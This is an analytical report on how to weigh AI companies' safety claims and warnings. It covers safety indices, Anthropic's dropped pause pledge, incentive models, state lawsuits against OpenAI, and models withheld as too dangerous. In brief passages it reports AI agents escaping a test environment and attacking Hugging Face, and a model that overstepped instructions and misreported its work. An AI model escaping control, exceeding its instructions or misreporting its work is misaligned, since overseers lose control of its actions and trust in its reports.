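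The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both promises and conduct. For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute gathered public material and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Reviewers graded the areas they knew about and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

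Some of the indicators reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute, such as by completing the survey or endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards.

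A broader objection is that such scores reward paperwork. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess documents and not what companies do. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Anthropic's framework ranked first in SaferAI's assessment while the company's bioweapon classifiers were still turned off for its contractors. Such scores can also penalise candour, because a company that promises to pause without intending to gets credit for the promise and loses it by admitting the truth.

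The scores are still useful for the narrower purpose of showing how much a company has promised that outsiders can hold it to, which for most of these companies is very little. They should also be cited with their date, because SaferAI published its assessment in 2025 and Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced the following February.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities outran its safety procedures. It weakened this promise in October 2024. If it could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company wrote that it was "maintaining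 our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It still promised to pause training in some cases, such as when a new model needed stronger security than the company had.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up the general promise. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it promises to delay a highly capable model as needed only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. It kept its existing safeguards but turned several stricter measures for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced the risk reports and a "roadmap" of public safety goals, and it grades its own progress toward those goals.

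Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, some of the highest safeguards were impossible for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the strictest of its security standards "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that a company that paused alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

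Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a further reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would set it back badly and bring little benefit to the public. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not crossed the threshold. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow. A company that would not have to stop or slow down should find it easier to report a high risk honestly.

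Anthropic's defenders also point out that the promise was never absolute. The first policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's analysts had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They first reacted negatively to the new policy, but came to prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

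Critics replied that many people had taken the promise seriously, and that Anthropic's employees had encouraged them to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When an earlier critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka replies that nobody has committed to a pause if they can change the commitment at any time.

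Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. He is less sure how much harm this did. Some commenters wrote that people had chosen careers because of the promise, and he answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that an exception in the second policy does not excuse the change. That exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. Under the new policy, it can cross such a threshold first. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open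 for business". The MisAnthropic Statement, a later public statement against the company, repeated the charge that Anthropic had weakened its pledges.

### Learning or retreat

Some of the critics do not want Anthropic to go back to its old policy. Habryka considers that policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change openly instead of quietly breaking the promise later. Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without treating the change itself as dishonourable. These positions are partly compatible, because a company can be right to drop a bad promise and still deserve less trust when it makes the next one.

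A company that changes a promise has learned something if new evidence shows that the promised measure does not work, but it is retreating if the reason is that keeping the promise has become expensive. Anthropic's decision was partly learning and partly retreat. It activated stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still lacked convincing evidence that the risk was high. It had learned that the evidence may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is a good reason to redesign the thresholds.

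It is a weaker reason to remove the pause. The case for removing it rests mainly on the view that a company should not stop while others continue, and Karnofsky writes that he never thought unilateral commitments of this kind were a good idea. He also does not regard the poor prospects for regulation as a recent discovery. But the promise was becoming more burdensome. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without a pause or something close to one.

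The replacement is stronger on disclosure than on action. The risk reports have given outsiders facts they would not otherwise have had, including the training errors whose disclosure impressed Mowshowitz in August. But as GovAI's analysts noted, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic explained the pause at length but was less open about the revision as a whole. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0, and under the strict standard, Anthropic's announcement did not identify 58 of them. One was the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

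GovAI's analysts worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Some had already weakened theirs before 2026. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind had begun letting comparisons with competitors' models influence its release decisions.

The same analysts suggested promises that Anthropic could keep regardless of what its competitors do, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability. These would cost far less than a pause and are specific enough for an outsider to notice if Anthropic broke or removed them.

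## What a company's motives do and do not show

Outsiders often cannot check a safety statement, so many of them ask what the company gains if people believe it. Critics who call a statement hype assume the company wants its model to look powerful, while those who call it safety-washing assume the company wants to start selling the model. Companies have both motives, but also others that conflict with them.

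### Seven incentives

Each incentive in this table can give a company reasons to stress the dangers of AI and reasons to play them down.

| Incentive | Reason to stress danger | Reason to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | A model that can break into a bank must also be good at programming | Businesses and parents avoid products that might hurt them |
| Investors and share offerings | Great power suggests great profits, and caution looks like good management | Investors fear accidents, lawsuits and late releases |
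| Recruitment | Researchers who worry about AI want an employer that takes the risk seriously | Some staff will leave if they think their employer is building something catastrophic |
| Rivalry | Warnings cast doubt on less careful competitors | A company that finds its own model dangerous may have to release it after its rivals |
| Regulation | Strict rules may keep smaller competitors out | The same rules may hold back the company's own models |
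| Legal liability | A company that warned its customers is harder to sue for deceiving them | An admission can become evidence in court |
| Beliefs of staff | Some staff think AI could cause a catastrophe | Others think the risk is small, or that their own company has it under control |

Some of the people who warn about AI believe their own warnings. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. His colleague Samuel Marks also thought AI could cause human extinction, and named commercial pressure as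 one reason companies continue despite the risk. So sincere fear and a commercial motive can exist in the same company, and even in the same person.

Incentives can also affect what people sincerely believe, as Karnofsky feared would happen under Anthropic's old policy. This can happen without anyone lying, if staff look harder for flaws in a worrying test result than in a reassuring one.

Regulation is an especially uncertain source of profit. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by the academics Asawa and Gonzalez, argues that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that limit competition. But it notes that the US government was already restricting the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models, even with safeguards. A company that persuades a government that AI is dangerous can't be sure the resulting rules will suit it.

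A profit motive alone therefore doesn't show whether a company will exaggerate a danger or understate it, because that depends on the claim. Most of these incentives favour saying both that AI is very powerful and dangerous and that this company handles it with care. When Anthropic answered Coxon, it spoke of "unprecedented risks" and of having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A reader has more reason to suspect exaggeration in an executive's essay about future AI, and understatement when a company decides whether its newest model has crossed a threshold that would delay its release.

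### How much a warning should count

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs the sender nothing, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is believable because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. An essay about the dangers of AI is close to cheap talk. Giving up a year of sales is a costly signal if the company could have made those sales.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, so a reader who knows nothing else should put the chance of danger at 20%. Companies issue warnings for 80% of the dangerous models and, because warnings are easy to issue and bring attention, for 40% of the harmless ones. Among 100 models, this makes 16 justified warnings and 32 unjustified ones. A reader who sees a warning should therefore raise the estimate to 16 in 48, or 33%.

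Now suppose a warning delays the release, so companies issue one for only 10% of harmless models. There are still 16 justified warnings but only 8 unjustified ones, so the chance that a model with a warning is dangerous rises to 16 in 24, or 67%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *d* is the chance of danger beforehand, *a* the rate of warnings for dangerous models and *b* the rate for harmless ones, then

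chance of danger after a warning = *da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*)

| Kind of warning | Dangerous models with a warning (of 20) | Harmless models with a warning (of 80) | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Cheap | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| Equally common for both | 16 | 64 | 20% |

Silence is also informative in this example. If a company doesn't give a warning that is easy to make, the chance that its model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 8%, because only 4 of the 52 models without such a warning are dangerous.

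A delay makes a warning stronger evidence of danger only if it discourages a larger share of unjustified warnings than of justified ones. If the delay also discouraged half of the justified warnings, there would be 8 of each kind, and a warning would raise the chance of danger only to 50%. There is some reason to expect an uneven effect, because any company that delays a release loses sales, but one that believes its model is dangerous also avoids a possible disaster.

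### When a false statement stops paying

A reader may also trust a claim that is easy to make if the company would suffer for lying. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a simple model of this for AI agents, such as a trader that proposes deals and a risk manager that audits them, but the same reasoning applies to a company and the public.

Suppose that a model is unsafe and the company is deciding whether to call it safe. If the public accepts the false statement, the company gains *V*. If someone exposes it, the company loses *L* and doesn't get *V*. The probability of exposure is *p*, so the false statement brings in (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* on average. An honest statement brings in nothing, since the company cannot sell the model as safe. Honesty pays at least as well when

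(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* ≤ 0, which is the same as *p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V*

If *V* is $10 million and *L* is $40 million (again, invented figures), the condition becomes *p* ≥ 10/50, so lying stops being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches 20%. At 10% the company would still gain $5 million on average by lying, and at 30% it would lose $5 million.

A higher penalty can make up for weak checking. If *L* rises to $90 million, a 10% chance of exposure is enough. A bigger prize raises the chance needed, to 50% when *V* and *L* are both $40 million. If the company keeps what it earned before it was exposed, the chance needed under the original figures rises from 20% to 25%.

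An honest report may cost more than a false one, since thorough testing is more expensive than writing a reassuring paragraph. If the difference is $5 million, the required chance of exposure in the original example rises from 20% to 30%. Bańka and Chudziak also include these costs, but their final condition reverses the signs of the two costs. The version here follows from the payoffs they give.

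The model only works for statements that someone could show to be false, such as a claim about the number of test runs. A claim that the risk of catastrophe is "low" is hard to disprove, because a catastrophe may not happen even if the risk was high, so *p* is close to zero however large the penalty. The model also assumes that the company knows the truth. A company that sincerely misjudges its product is not deciding whether to lie, though a large *L* gives it a reason to check its facts before it speaks.

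### "They profit from it, so it is false"

Written out in full, the argument from motive has three premises:

1. The company benefits if people believe the statement.
2. A company makes any statement that benefits it, whether or not the statement is true.
3. A statement that a company would make whether or not it is true is false.

A company often does benefit from its safety statements, but a critic has to show that it benefits on balance, not just name one incentive. Whether the company would make a statement even if it were false depends on how much the company gives up by making it and how likely the falsehood is to be exposed. A company might plausibly make a vague false claim in an advertisement, but it is much less likely to report a false result for a test that an outside evaluator can repeat.

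The third premise is wrong. In the last row of the table above, companies warn about harmless models as often as about dangerous ones, so a warning leaves the chance of danger unchanged at 20%. The warning is uninformative, but that doesn't show it is false. True statements can also be profitable, as when the maker of an effective vaccine earns money by saying that it works.

If a company would say the same thing whether or not it was true, its statement is weak evidence, and a reader needs evidence from somewhere else. Asawa and Gonzalez reason this way. They accept that the companies may not be acting in bad faith but think it naive to take their policy advice at face value, because nobody can fully separate the advice from the companies' interests. They point to medicine, where private companies develop drugs but are not the only ones who judge whether the drugs are valid.

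People sometimes make the opposite inference and believe a warning because it seems to go against the company's interests. The first step of that inference is just as weak, because the warning may help the company in ways they have overlooked. A sincere estimate can also be inaccurate. Hubinger's remarks are good evidence that he is worried about extinction, but the 10% figure still needs a supporting argument. The same standard applies to critics, who also have motives.

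### The warnings of September 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the leading American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. They made the case in essays, in social media posts and at the United Nations. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an investigation carried by ABC News, the Associated Press (AP) asked what the two companies stood to gain.

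AP's explanation was money and influence. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed fresh capital, and congressional elections were weeks away. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told AP that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, argued that the biggest companies could also use their reputation for safety to attract investors and suppliers, and so build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. His argument appears in a version of the story that Hürriyet Daily News published as *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026).

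An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. If so, the share offering cannot explain why Anthropic first called for it, though it may help explain why the company did so this loudly in September. The reply is a weaker answer to Rolfes, because a company can want protection from competitors long before it sells shares.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, noted that the company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". A pause deserves more weight than a speech because it can require a company to give something up. How much more depends on how long it lasted, what OpenAI gave up, and whether the company had other reasons to stop. OpenAI representatives also said that they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic and Google, and that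 independent auditors should check the companies if the government would not regulate them.

In the model, a company that lets auditors in raises *p*, the chance that someone will expose a false statement, so a company with much to hide would be reluctant to do it. But calling for audits carries very little risk until somebody conducts them with proper access. City AM mentioned a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A British government spokesperson said that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic, and METR did test Mythos 5.1 before launch. Even so, Anthropic was itself choosing which outsiders to admit while it was calling for independent testing.

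The political situation made it doubtful that the warnings would lead to regulation that benefited the companies. President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down. A company that repeated the warnings risked annoying the administration. But it might have been betting that attitudes would change after the elections, as Rolfes suspected, and Democratic governors were already eager to show that they took the warnings seriously.

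AP's reporting therefore shows that the companies could profit from their warnings, but not whether profit was the reason for them or whether the danger was real. Its most useful criticism came from Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. She argued that talk of unproven future threats draws attention away from harms that are already here, such as the military use of AI to kill people, and from other awkward topics such as surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres. This criticism would hold even if every warning were true and sincere. Critics can also use it to look for dangers that a company rarely mentions.

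Governments may not need to settle the question of motive before they act. That month, the British politician Darren Jones wrote that opinions ranged from fear of "the end of humanity" to charges of "marketing hype" before the share offerings. He thought governments had to step in either way, and he called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Soon afterwards, false reassurance became potentially much more expensive for OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company, each in their own state's courts. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can enforce its laws against deceiving consumers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The main charge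 in all of them is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, especially to children.

Florida had brought a similar case in June. According to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), Florida's complaint begins with a picture of OpenAI's slogan "Built with safety in mind", followed by "Not so." The eight states also challenge more specific statements. They accuse OpenAI of rating its app as suitable for children of 12 or 13, and of failing to keep a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. They also say it misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Courts can compare statements like these with what the company did, which is much harder with a claim about the risk of catastrophe.

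The possible penalties give some idea of *L*. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Nobody knows yet how a court would count violations, but 100,000 of them would come to $1 billion, about what ChatGPT earned in a quarter at the end of 2024. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) mentions a larger precedent, the $18 billion settlement that Meta reached in August with nearly every state over harm to young social media users.

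Some of the demands could hurt more than a fine. Arkansas also wants a pause in the testing of advanced models. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the states are seeking court orders that could halt such testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. Florida has sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally as well as the company, and wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged deception (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In the model, such an order would take back *V*.

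Official investigations can also raise *p*, because investigators can obtain documents that outside readers of a system card will not see. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) revealed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC sent each company more than 50 pages of demands, covering marketing materials and security incidents. On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its share offering, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

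OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It conceded that no system can be perfect and asked for policies that apply to the whole industry. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may have happened before then. The states respond that nobody has shown the new version is safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children, found in October that some of the teen version's protections do not work as intended.

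California sued OpenAI on 16 November over an attack in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, yet learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The Attorney General also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Wells (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

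The California complaint also shows how liability can discourage honest warnings. To argue that the attack was foreseeable, the state points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years. A company's lawyers could conclude that it should say less about the dangers it sees. In the model, this added disadvantage of honesty means that the chance of exposure must be higher for honesty to be in the company's interest.

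Companies could also be held liable for staying silent if courts accept another of the states' theories. Arizona accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by omission, including by not disclosing design choices that made users dependent on ChatGPT. It also alleges that OpenAI hid hacking incidents from consumers.

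## When a company says its model is too dangerous to release

A company that withholds a finished model gives up sales, so its decision should count for more than a speech about the dangers of AI. But announcing the decision also brings publicity, and the company may have other reasons to wait. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

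| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | People could mass-produce fake news | People could break into important computer systems | The model overstepped its instructions and misreported its work |
| Published evidence | Sample texts and a small version of the model | Examples of security flaws, test scores and a long system card | A brief description of the faults |
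| Cost of withholding | Little, because OpenAI had no product to sell | About nine weeks of general sales | A launch planned for October |
| Outside reaction | Some saw prudence, others a stunt | Experts disagreed about the size of the danger | Scientists approved but wanted independent oversight |
| What happened next | OpenAI published the full model that November | Anthropic released a successor with safeguards in June | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

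### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model that wrote so fluently that the company feared people would use it to produce fake news. It released a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Some researchers considered this a wise precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI lost little by waiting, and the announcement made it much better known.

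OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, which gave it time to look for misuse before each new release. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model. It had probably overestimated the immediate danger, but it may have done so sincerely.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It was the first time in seven years that a major developer had called a model too dangerous for the public, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI models were better at this work than all but the most skilled humans. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers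 had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that what had worried them most was the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. This was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

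The same ability helps defenders, who can repair a flaw if they find it before an attacker does. Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing and promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million returned, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5.1. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

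Anthropic was therefore withholding the model from the general public while preparing to sell it to some of the world's richest companies. It did give up general sales for about nine weeks. The $100 million overstates what else it gave up, because it values computing at Anthropic's own selling price. Anthropic also benefited, since limited access can make a product feel more important and its maker look responsible, as PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* points out.

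Anthropic couldn't publish most of its evidence without helping attackers, since 99% of the flaws hadn't been fixed. It described a few that developers had already fixed, some of them decades old. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash of its report on the flaw, a short string of characters calculated from the text that changes if the text is edited at all. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company already had that report in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

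### The missing error rates

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or said how often the model reported flaws that were not there (its false-positive rate). AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her argument that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image and made it harder for experts to check the claims.

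False reports of software flaws are a serious problem. Anyone can ask a chatbot to find a flaw, but a programmer may need hours to establish that the reported flaw doesn't exist. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) quotes developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recalling that only a few months earlier most open-source projects had thought of AI-generated reports as "unwanted slop".

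Other critics found the same gap. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, says the 244-page system card contains neither a count of the flaws nor a false-positive rate. The claim of "thousands" of flaws came from the announcement and an accompanying blog post. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that the claim rested on only 198 manual reviews.

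Anthropic later published figures that answer part of this objection. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the flyingpenguin blog, set them out to show how few of the reported flaws anyone had confirmed:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws it rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Flaws in that group that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real (90.6%) | about 1,587 |

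Fewer than one in ten of the checked reports were false. If the same rate held for all 6,202 reports, about 5,600 would be real, and Anthropic's claim of "thousands" would be accurate. But the unchecked reports may be less reliable, because reviewers may have started with the most convincing ones. A real flaw may also be less serious than the model rated it.

Confirmed flaws also still have to be repaired. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that by late May Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and developers had repaired 97. Krikorian notes that most of the disclosed flaws are not working attacks.

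Khlaaf's objection was therefore fair in April, and Anthropic has answered it only in part. A false-positive rate for Mythos doesn't measure how many of the same flaws an older tool would have found. Anthropic gave one striking example, a flaw that automated tools missed even though they had run the line of code containing it five million times. A proper comparison would run both kinds of tool on the same software and count the flaws each found and missed.

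### Gary Marcus's three reasons

The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, wrote that "we were played". Later tests are relevant to all the reasons he gave in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*.

Marcus first objected that Anthropic had turned off "sandboxing", which made the model's job much easier than a real attacker's. A sandbox confines a program, so someone who takes control of it can't reach the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, so an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the browser with another in the sandbox. An attack that works with the sandbox off may therefore fail against an ordinary user.

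Britain's AI Security Institute describes a similar reservation about its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of ten attempts. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

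Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Marcus's first reason therefore does limit what the evidence proved, but the model could still do harm because many real organisations are poorly defended too.

Marcus also argued that models with publicly available weights could already do a fair amount of the same work, at least in a simplified setup. Later results from a competitor support him. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the institute's simulated attack in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported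 that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete the institute's other simulation.

This second reason is a stronger objection to the limited release than to the warning. If other models have the same abilities, withholding one protects people less, but the danger is more widespread. Anthropic itself had written in April that such abilities would soon spread, and presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders.

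Finally, Marcus considered the model only incrementally better than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had reported "a striking leap" in many test scores. Mythos Preview was the only model to reach the end of the British simulation, though its average of 22 completed steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, looks like steady progress.

Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a model has the same chance *q* of completing each step, and one failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is *q*³², which is about 3% if *q* is 90% and 27% if *q* is 96%. A small improvement at each step can turn an attack that almost never works into one that works fairly often.

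The results from Firefox also suggest more than a small improvement. Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws in one version of the browser. It fixed 271 in another version after an early version of Mythos Preview searched the code. Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called this "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mozilla did not run a controlled comparison, so part of the difference may come from a longer search or from experience with the first one. Mozilla also wrote that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws.

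Mozilla is not a neutral source, since it worked with Anthropic and got early access. But it had to repair the flaws itself, and it would have gained little from spending weeks on false reports. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport suspected, based on some early tests, that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few benchmarks. Mozilla's account counts against that suspicion because it describes repairs to a widely used browser, not benchmark scores.

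Security experts disagreed. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the announcement a "PR success, if nothing else" and said that many professors in the field regarded the model as more of what they had expected. Martin thought it was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw such limited releases as marketing, though most agreed that AI had made hacking much more dangerous. Swire added that security companies and executives in charge of security also have reasons to stress the worst case, so their alarm is not independent confirmation of Anthropic's.

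### Other explanations for the delay

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to offer the model to everyone. The high price is consistent with a shortage, but equally consistent with charging rich customers what they are willing to pay. If computing power was short, Anthropic lost fewer sales by waiting, because it could not have served many more customers anyway. The delay would then be weaker evidence of danger. To test this explanation, an outsider would need to know how much spare capacity Anthropic had in April and how much it had added by June.

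Another suspicion is that Anthropic wanted to raise its valuation before its coming share offering. Marcus recalled that the company's valuation had risen sharply after the Mythos announcement. A higher valuation could more than make up for nine weeks of lost sales. But this motive explains the dramatic announcement better than the delay, since a company seeking investors also wants to show revenue from its best product.

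Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for such risks, said Anthropic did not truly know "the best way to roll out models like this", according to The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026).

### "Scare, hype, release"

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Marcus took it as vindication. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that the world had not ended and that the model was suddenly no longer too dangerous to release. He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. In his view, they had been using the same "scare, hype, release" strategy for seven years.

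Two quiet months are weak evidence against Anthropic's warning, because it was about what might happen if the model were widely available, and the model wasn't. Cyber Daily's *Outsiders are already accessing Anthropic’s new AI model* (2026) reported that a handful of unauthorised users had reached it within weeks, but such limited access cannot show what would have happened after a general release.

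The June release doesn't establish much either. Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted people to use models of this class "at scale", once it had safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. Fable 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had safeguards and was available to anyone. In October, security professionals still had to apply to Anthropic for versions that block less. Marcus leaves out this difference when he says that "anyone can now use it".

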